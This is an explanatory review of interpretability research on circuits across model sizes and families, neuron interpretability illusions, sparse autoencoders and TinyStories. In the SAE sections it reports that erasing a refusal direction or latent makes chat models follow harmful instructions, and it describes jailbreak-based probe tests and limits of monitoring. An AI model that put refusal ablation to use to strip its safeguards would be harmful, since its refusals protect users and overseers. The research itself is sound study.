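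Understanding the components was harder. Some heads attended to the correct letter, apparently by using a signal such as "third item in the list". But this signal only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. The researchers also could not compare model sizes, because that requires a task that the smallest model can do. The 1B and 7B versions of Chinchilla chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while the 70B version scored 68%.

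### Pythia through training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits in Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters and measured behaviour in models up to 12B. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a span of years with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens and had 154 saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the researchers used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

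The same types of head appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement at identifying indirect objects. The models from 410M to 2.8B learned this task fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models improved at about the pace of the 160M model.

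Individual heads changed roles during training, while performance stayed stable throughout. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that behaviour just as another head developed it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the circuit for indirect objects:

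score = (effect of ablating the heads that the circuit names) / (effect of ablating every head that could act at that step)

From 160M to 2.8B parameters, the scores were generally above 50% and remained stable once the circuit had formed. They were above 70% for the last step, where heads act directly on the logits. This supports the claim that the same kinds of head produce much of the behavior at each size, though other heads may also contribute. The 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models' circuits did. Heads that lower the logits of repeated words had hurt performance in GPT-2 Small, but they helped in Pythia because they lowered the logit of the wrong name. Since they already helped in the 160M model, size is unlikely to explain the difference from GPT-2 Small.

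Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the task about years, 0.72 for both the indirect-object and verb tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 could easily arise by chance. Larger models also contain more components overall, so their circuits may not take up a larger share of the model.

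### Different random seeds

A random seed determines a model's initial parameters. Trott tested how the seed affects previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, and measured attention to the preceding token in ten English stories at 16 checkpoints.

In nearly all of these models, the strongest previous-token head emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in this head's attention score. The training curves of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 within a model size and 0.95 across sizes. In larger models, the heads developed slightly earlier and faster and reached higher scores.

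The head's position varied much more. Even among the 14M models, which have only six layers, the head was in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across sizes, it tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

The timing agrees less exactly than the correlations suggest. Any two curves that are low until about step 500 and high after step 2,000 will correlate strongly, and few checkpoints fall in between. All the models also shared their data and much of their training procedure. The agreement with induction heads is more reassuring, since Olsson and colleagues had found that these heads form after a similar number of tokens in models outside the Pythia family.

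Attention heads that develop as a model improves at a task may still do a different job in a larger model. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help to distinguish the senses of a word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In both Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, some heads began attending from "lamb" to the adjective around the time the model got better at telling the senses apart. When the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the 14M model attended to "of", so it had mostly been attending to the previous token. When a verb or another noun settled the meaning instead of an adjective, the 14M model used different heads. In the 410M model, several heads attended to the informative word in all of these cases.

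Ablating the two chosen heads in the 14M model had an effect about 30 times larger than ablating the six in the 410M model. Ablation had no detectable effect in the best layer of the 410M model, so the larger model's chosen heads were more general but less necessary. However, the 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so the researchers had 16 times as many chances in the larger model to find one that passed every test. They also measured ablation's effect only on the original sentences, so they don't know whether the general heads matter more on the altered ones.

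### Different architectures

Each of these series stays within one model family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three families at roughly constant size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of its 64 feed-forward networks, so about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active at a time. For each type of head in the indirect-object circuit, Xu selected the heads whose attention patterns matched that type and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points.

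| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found name-mover heads active throughout the Pythia series, because accuracy rose when Xu removed five of them from Pythia 1B. But when Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model came to prefer "John". Apparently, each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other. Path patching may detect a contribution that ablating a single group misses, because the rest of the model compensates for the ablation.

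Accuracy also exaggerates the differences between the models. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its accuracy unchanged but reduced its logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads matter in all three models, though not equally. Xu's baseline for GPT-2 Small also calls for some caution. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of his prompts. This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit in that same model, and it suggests that his prompts or scoring differed from theirs.

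Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes a broader claim about one design choice, whether attention heads share keys and values. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. He removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took for performance to fall by 80%.

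| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Repeated random tokens (induction) | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction task, so its count there means little. Venkatesh concludes that a model's architecture predicts circuit concentration better than its size does, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to analyse than researchers have assumed.

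The counts aren't directly comparable, though, because the query heads in a group share their keys and values, so one removal in Qwen2.5 disables six or seven of them. Six removals in the 1.5B model could therefore affect up to 36 query heads, against 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B, and the apparent advantage on induction could disappear. The gap on factual recall is too large for this to explain, but that result has a more serious problem. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the critical component is in the first layer, and the top heads for facts and for indirect objects belong to the same group. If two such different tasks depend on the same component, it probably does something general, such as the early processing of every token. Removing it would break many behaviours without revealing the circuit for any of them. Venkatesh's control for indirect objects removed a random head from a middle layer, so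 it couldn't rule this out.

The count for factual recall in the 0.5B model is also uncertain, because the paper reports one removal in one place and eight in another. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure as well as in attention. Isolating the effect of attention type would take two models trained identically in every other respect.

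### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits correspond across sizes, a small model's circuit should help to predict a large one's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this directly. They gave every attention head and feed-forward block in the small model an importance score, and collected the scores in a vector s. A learned matrix W converts them into scores for the large model's components, and a sigmoid function σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1:

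m = σ(sW)

The large model then runs with a mixture of activations. For component j,

A(j) = m(j)·A_clean(j) + (1 − m(j))·A_corrupt(j)

where the two activations come from a clean and a corrupted prompt, as in activation patching. Training adjusts W so that the mixed run gives nearly the same output as the clean run while m stays small on average. In the hardest test, Shao and colleagues trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

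Shao and colleagues scored each prediction by keeping progressively more of the top-ranked components and averaging how much of the model's performance these restored. A ranking that restored full performance at every circuit size would score 1. For comparison, they also computed importance scores directly on the large model. The results below are for multiple-choice questions, using the best of their training set-ups. The fifth column shows the ratio they reported. The last column shows this ratio recalculated after subtracting the random score from both figures.

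| Small → large model | Random W | Predicted | Direct | Predicted / direct | Above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

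Recovery falls as the gap between the Llama models widens, mainly because the direct method did much better on the 8B model than on the 3B model. The predictions scored close to 0.5 for all three pairs. The 103% recovery therefore reflects the direct method's low score at least as much as the quality of the prediction. On indirect objects, again from 1B to 3B, the prediction from other tasks scored 0.31 and the direct method 0.28. Shuffling the small model's scores before applying W also gave 0.28, so very little of the 0.31 depended on the small model's circuit.

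On other tasks, the small model clearly contributed to the prediction. For subtraction, the prediction scored 0.49, and shuffling the small model's scores reduced this to 0.25, the level of a random matrix. Matching layers by relative depth, without any training, also scored 0.25 on every task, which agrees with Trott's finding that position is a poor guide. Grouped-query attention alone can't explain the poor results for Qwen2.5, because the Llama 3 models use it too.

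### Do the studies disagree?

The two papers disagree mostly about what counts as the same circuit. Tigges and colleagues count two circuits as the same if the same types of head work together in the same order. By that standard, Xu's three models may well have related circuits, since S-inhibition heads affect the result in all of them. Xu asks which type of head matters most, and finds a different type in each model.

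The reported sizes of circuits differ for a similar reason. Tigges and colleagues counted the components that are enough to keep 80% of performance, whereas Venkatesh counted the removals that destroy 80% of it. A task may need a hundred components and still fail when one is missing. The circuits for indirect objects can therefore grow with model size in Tigges and colleagues' study while the number of removals in Pythia goes from five to two to three in Venkatesh's.

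No one has yet compared two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention, so we don't know whether it concentrates circuits. We also don't know whether the order of steps that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia holds across sizes in other families. Shao and colleagues studied two other families, but their method matches importance scores and doesn't identify what the heads do.

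The models in these series are all much smaller than the largest in use. Tigges and colleagues analysed circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a version with 405 billion. Chinchilla is closer in size, but it is a single case. The tasks are also narrow, since most prompts are short, templated sentences with a one-token answer.

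The choice of tasks may favour consistency across model sizes. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks simple enough for small models, and by the end of training all but the smallest of their models performed about equally well. A larger model would gain little from a different mechanism on such tasks. Tigges and colleagues think it quite possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show a different pattern.

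## One model, different text: how the data changes what neurons and features seem to mean

Comparisons across model sizes use much the same test sentences for each model. Researchers can instead keep one trained model fixed and change the text they use to interpret it. If the interpretation changes, the cause can't be a difference between models.

### Ten sentences from four corpora

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often run a large collection of sentences through the model and read the ones that produce the strongest response in that neuron. If the top ten share a topic or a form, that seems to be the neuron's meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering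 dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer summarizes each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron.

The top sentences for neuron 221 suggest a clear but different meaning in each dataset. In the Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, they opened with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

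To see how common this was, the experimenters had annotators read sets of ten sentences and note any pattern. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, others were the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted sum of the 768 numbers), and the rest were random samples.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
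|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random samples rarely produced a pattern, so the annotators weren't just imagining them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern doesn't show that a neuron is a special unit of meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but this average is based on a small sample. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25 sets, so the annotators can't have read the top sentences of 25 neurons in every corpus.

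### Why one direction seems to mean several things

A neuron or feature can seem to mean different things in different text, just as "north" can seem to mean different things in different countries. The ten northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, and the ten northernmost in Norway are mostly Arctic ports. Someone who saw only the Italian list might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking", when the towns share a language because they are neighbours.

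Bolukbasi and colleagues give a similar explanation for BERT. Sentences from the four corpora lie in different regions of its activation space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another, but in a different way for each corpus. Annotators are another source of error, since some found a pattern in just over half of the sets they read and others in nearly all of them.

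Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT could represent a concept. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common. A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where a particular corpus lies.

They looked for such directions with 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus into five equal groups by activation and tested whether a token became steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, of which two are steady, so about 1.7% of the pairs of neuron and token would pass by chance in a single corpus. Between 23% and 30% passed in any single corpus, but only 1.9% passed in all four. If the results in the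 four corpora were independent, about 0.5% would pass in all four, which is the product of the single-corpus rates. BERT therefore has some global directions, but fewer than one in ten of the pairs that passed in one corpus passed in all of them.

The evidence that annotators mostly saw local clusters is weaker. If they did, the top sentences should be about as close to each other as each is to its nearest neighbours. A measure of this closeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are very low. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only the last layer in detail.

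### Simplified models on unfamiliar input

Researchers often reduce a model's activations to a few dimensions before studying them, assuming the reduced version still behaves like the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running the reduced version as a model in its own right.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, and the attention head in the second layer does this by matching queries with keys. The researchers simplified the model by keeping only the few directions that captured most of the variation in keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. With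 only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket structures the original had seen in training. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

A second simplification, which made the head give all its attention to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better.

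Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these models on Java, simplified one attention head at a time, and tested on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the three new languages than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head, agreement on such names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, so even this well-understood mechanism uses more dimensions than the simplification kept. However, they found no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

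Fitting the simplification on more varied text might help, but a method that keeps only the largest variation would still discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation in any text, even if the model needs that feature on unfamiliar input. These models are very small, and Friedman and colleagues leave open whether large language models behave the same way.

### The text an SAE learns from

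With BERT, the corpus affected only how people interpreted neurons that the model already had. The choice of corpus also shapes the features of a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder learns them from the model's activations on that corpus.

Refusal provides a test of how much this matters. Chat models decline harmful requests, and earlier research found that a single direction in their activations can control refusal. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Erasing it stops the model from refusing. The calculation doesn't involve an SAE, so the direction can serve as an independent target.

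One team compared two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a large corpus of mainly web pages and documents, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The table shows how much of the variance in the model's activations each SAE could reproduce.

| SAE's training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
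|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, by about six percentage points. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate that direction better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did. The conversation latent was active at the end of harmful requests, whereas one of the top three latents from the Pile SAE was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. Erasing the conversation latent's direction from the model's activations made the model comply with harmful instructions slightly more often than erasing the refusal direction did.

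The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the text mattered more than the version of the model. Their explanation is that harmful requests are rare in the Pile, and an SAE gains little by using a latent for a rare feature, as Michaud and colleagues also argued. But the comparison covers one very small model with one SAE per corpus, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

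### SAE latents as detectors on new kinds of text

If a latent matches a concept in the model, it should keep tracking that concept when the text changes. Several teams tested this with probes. A dense probe uses all of a model's activations, while a sparse SAE probe uses only one or a few latents. Researchers expected the sparse probe to do worse on familiar text because it has less information, but they hoped it would generalise better because it is less able to rely on accidental properties of the training examples.

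Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification tasks for Gemma-2-9B, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the method that performed best on validation data, first without SAE probes among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

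For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also created a covariate shift, in which the text changes but the question stays the same. For example, they translated some prompts and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Logistic regression on the raw activations often generalised better than the SAE probes.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but reached only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. A researcher who tested only English text would reasonably have labelled the latent "living room", though "the English phrase 'living room'" would have been more accurate.

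Sparse probes might also fail because some of their latents pick up accidental properties of the training data. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the latents in eight-latent probes on three of the shifted tasks by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so the probes failed mainly because the relevant latents themselves didn't generalise.

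Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, to search SAEs for Gemma 2 for latents that detect this concept. In the later of the two layers they examined, the best single latent classified new SQuAD questions with an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for a dense probe.

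They then tried the same latents and probes on four other datasets, with mixed results. In one, answerable prompts give values for n and v and ask for n / v, while unanswerable prompts give n and u and ask for n × t without giving t. Several latents and the dense probe did well here. Another asks for the age of a person, either a celebrity such as Gerard Butler or someone the model couldn't know. The dense probe did badly on it, while a few latents did fairly well. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

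Combining several latents improved accuracy over the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets. In the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for three of the other datasets, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. The usual search can therefore miss a suitable latent. The model may also have no general concept of answerability, only separate signals for missing variables, unknown people and passages that don't contain the answer.

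In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, a more practical target. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording meant to get a model past its refusals. Some of the harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that the probes had not seen.

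The dense probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. Sparse probes with at least five latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on conversations improved the results but did not close the gap. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did slightly worse than those trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

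The comparison slightly favours the dense probe, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. While inspecting the latents, they noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Without that correction, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks. SAEs were useful here for checking the data, although Kantamneni and colleagues also found such flaws in their own datasets with ordinary probes.

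Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, has questioned what these results show about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better than dense ones, because the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it uses only a few sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and are now less sure that even an ideal SAE should make sparse probes generalise better. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents to keep or discard. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this in their pruning experiment, with a language model as the judge, but it helped only a little.

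Goodfire, a company that has used SAE probes to detect personal information in text for the technology firm Rakuten, has a different objection. It argues that the published tests may underestimate the value of SAEs on messier data because they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. That description doesn't fit the two studies well, since the DeepMind team tested on unseen jailbreaks, and Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels without finding an average benefit from SAEs. But one of their results supports Goodfire's argument. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, where about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong, a single latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic regression.

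### From a base model to its chat version

The results on refusal might suggest that an SAE trained on ordinary web text is of little use for a chat model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found that such SAEs transfer fairly well. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 2 billion tokens of general text. They then measured the fraction of variance unexplained,

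FVU = Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

where a is an activation, â is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and ā is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always using the average.

Galichin and colleagues first changed the text, then the model. Giving the base model conversations instead of general text raised the FVU by about 5%, and replacing it with its chat version added another 2–3%. Across the six models they tested, changing the text again mattered more than changing the model. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no loss, perhaps because their original training data already included many conversations.

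The transfer could be trivial if chat training hardly changed the activations, so Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens on which the base and chat versions of a model produced clearly different vectors, about 13–17% of the total. The SAE's reconstruction of the chat vector was closer to the chat vector than the base model's vector was. But the base and chat vectors activated largely different latents. Of the latents active for either vector, 10–50% were active for both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active rather than creating new ones, and call this feature drift.

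However, an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still fail on one important concept, as their own work shows. They chose the 64 latents from the SAE for Gemma-2-2B whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions. The best combination of these latents left 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. This fits the earlier result on Qwen, where the SAE trained on the Pile did acceptably on average but poorly on refusal. SAEs trained directly on the chat models with conversations also reconstructed better in every setting, despite training on only a quarter as much text.

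### Whether the same features come back

If an SAE's features belong to the model, a second SAE trained on similar text should find them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this on a single web corpus, FineWeb, in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs of four designs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

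The small amounts of training data were nearly enough for good reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained, on a scale where 1 means all of it. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million.

Every latent has two directions, one that determines when it is active and one that it contributes to the reconstruction. To compare individual features, Ghosh and colleagues used each direction separately to pair every latent in the smaller run with one in the 500-million-token run, maximizing the total similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as having a counterpart if it had the same partner in both pairings, and as shared only if the cosine similarity was also above 0.7 for both directions. The table gives the results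 for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent and its counterpart can be active on quite different text. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the smaller run was active on medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart was active on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents were active on comparatives followed by "than".

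The choice of text within the corpus also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples contained more activations that were unusually large. They produced latents with more accurate automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse.

These figures don't show how many features two full-sized runs would share. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. The runs with less data may have shared more features because they began from the same random parameters. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. If the runs did begin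 from the same parameters, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

Gerasimov and colleagues, whom Ghosh and colleagues also cite, interpret this less pessimistically. The latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction, and they lie in small groups of dimensions that recur from run to run. SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore locate the information in the same dimensions but divide it into features differently. One would also expect this from the continuous features that Bhalla and colleagues studied, because they have no single natural division.

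### What a domain-specific SAE can remedy

One response to these failures is to train a separate SAE on text from the domain of interest, such as conversations or biology. This helped in both the refusal experiment and the DeepMind tests. There are two explanations for why, and they imply different things about what an SAE feature is.

One explanation is that the SAE's coverage is incomplete. The model would have the feature whatever text researchers use, but an SAE with too few latents would leave it out if it were rare in the corpus. A much larger SAE trained on mixed text should then find the features of every domain, and a domain-specific SAE would find some of them with less compute. The refusal latent fits this explanation well. Researchers calculated the refusal direction without an SAE, and erasing the latent changed the model's behaviour, so there is good reason to think the latent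 corresponds to something in the model.

The other explanation is that the way an SAE divides the activations depends on its sample, so a different sample produces different features. The results from Ghosh and colleagues are hard to explain by coverage alone. Their SAEs were all trained on the same corpus and reconstructed the activations about equally well, yet in the BatchTopK design, fewer than a third of the latents in the smaller runs closely matched one in the largest. Under this explanation, a domain-specific SAE can still be useful, but its list of features partly describes the domain.

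Each explanation is probably true of some latents, and researchers can't tell from a good reconstruction score which applies to a given one. They can train more SAEs with other seeds and other text to see whether the latent reappears, and check its label on text from outside the domain, as was done with French translations for "living room". The researchers who ran the refusal experiment had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely to work. Training an SAE for a particular domain requires knowing the domain in advance. This seriously limits its use for monitoring a deployed model, because the most important inputs may be of a kind that no one included in the corpus.

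## Small models trained on machine-written stories

Nobody can check an interpretation of a commercial model against all its training data, because the data is vast and usually secret. Researchers can avoid this problem by training very small models on text they control completely. A common choice is TinyStories, a set of short children's stories generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025) called TinyStories a widely used toy setup for interpretability and counted 23 search results for it on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

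### Making TinyStories

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked why models of about 125 million parameters, such as GPT-2 Small, rarely wrote more than a few consistent words. English might be too complex for a network of that size, or the network might be unable to learn English along with all the facts in web text. To distinguish between these explanations, they needed a corpus with ordinary grammar and everyday reasoning but little else.

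Simply asking a language model for easy stories produced very repetitive ones, so TinyStories built its prompts from a list of about 1,500 basic words. Each prompt asked for a story of a few paragraphs that used words a three-year-old would probably understand and included one verb, one noun and one adjective chosen at random from the list. Prompts also asked for randomly chosen features, such as a dialogue or a moral. Given "decorate", "thunder", "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending, GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof.

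Even very small models trained on these stories wrote fluently. Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade models' completions of about 50 story openings. A model with fewer than 10 million parameters scored 7.7 out of 10 for grammar and 8.0 for consistency with the opening, while GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, scored 6.4 and 6.0. The test favoured the small model because it was trained only on children's stories.

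To check whether the models were copying, Eldan and Li also cut 100 training stories short and had the models finish them. Most runs of four or five tokens in the new endings did not occur in the training data. This rules out copying whole passages, but they could not rule out what they call complex template matching, in which a model reuses the plan of a story and changes the details.

### How uniform the stories are

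The random words varied the content of the stories more than their form. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, counted four-word phrases in a tenth of the dataset and found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories, "there was a little" in 28% and "a little girl named" in 17%. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, report that more than half of the stories begin with "Once upon a time", followed by a comma in three-quarters of those cases.

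The vocabulary of TinyStories is larger than Eldan and Li intended. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) counted about 64,000 distinct words, some of which are presumably names and misspellings. But a similar amount of filtered web text contained about 5 million.

### How uniform text can produce an artefact

When many stories open with the same words, a word's position in the opening predicts which word it is. Suppose a neuron is active on "time" near the start of a story, and a researcher concludes that it recognises expressions of time. In more than half of the stories, "time" is the fourth word, so a neuron that responded only to the fourth position would look much the same.

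Researchers have measured both the stories' uniform opening and its effect on a model's parameters. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on TinyStories, with a design that lets researchers read directly from the parameters how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. Among about 10 million pairs of tokens, the strongest link was from the start of the text to "once". The link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Finke and colleagues did not look for a neuron that researchers had mislabelled by confusing position with meaning, so that confusion is an inference.

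A limited vocabulary probably also reduces the number of features to find. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured the smaller variety of words and phrases, but the link to fewer features is again an inference. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives it some support. The paper proposes a five-layer model trained on TinyStories as a testbed for interpretability methods. The model's neurons specialise in surface patterns of syntax, the states of characters and simple narrative conventions. The paper attributes the lack of more abstract features to the model's limited capacity, so the stories may not be the only cause.

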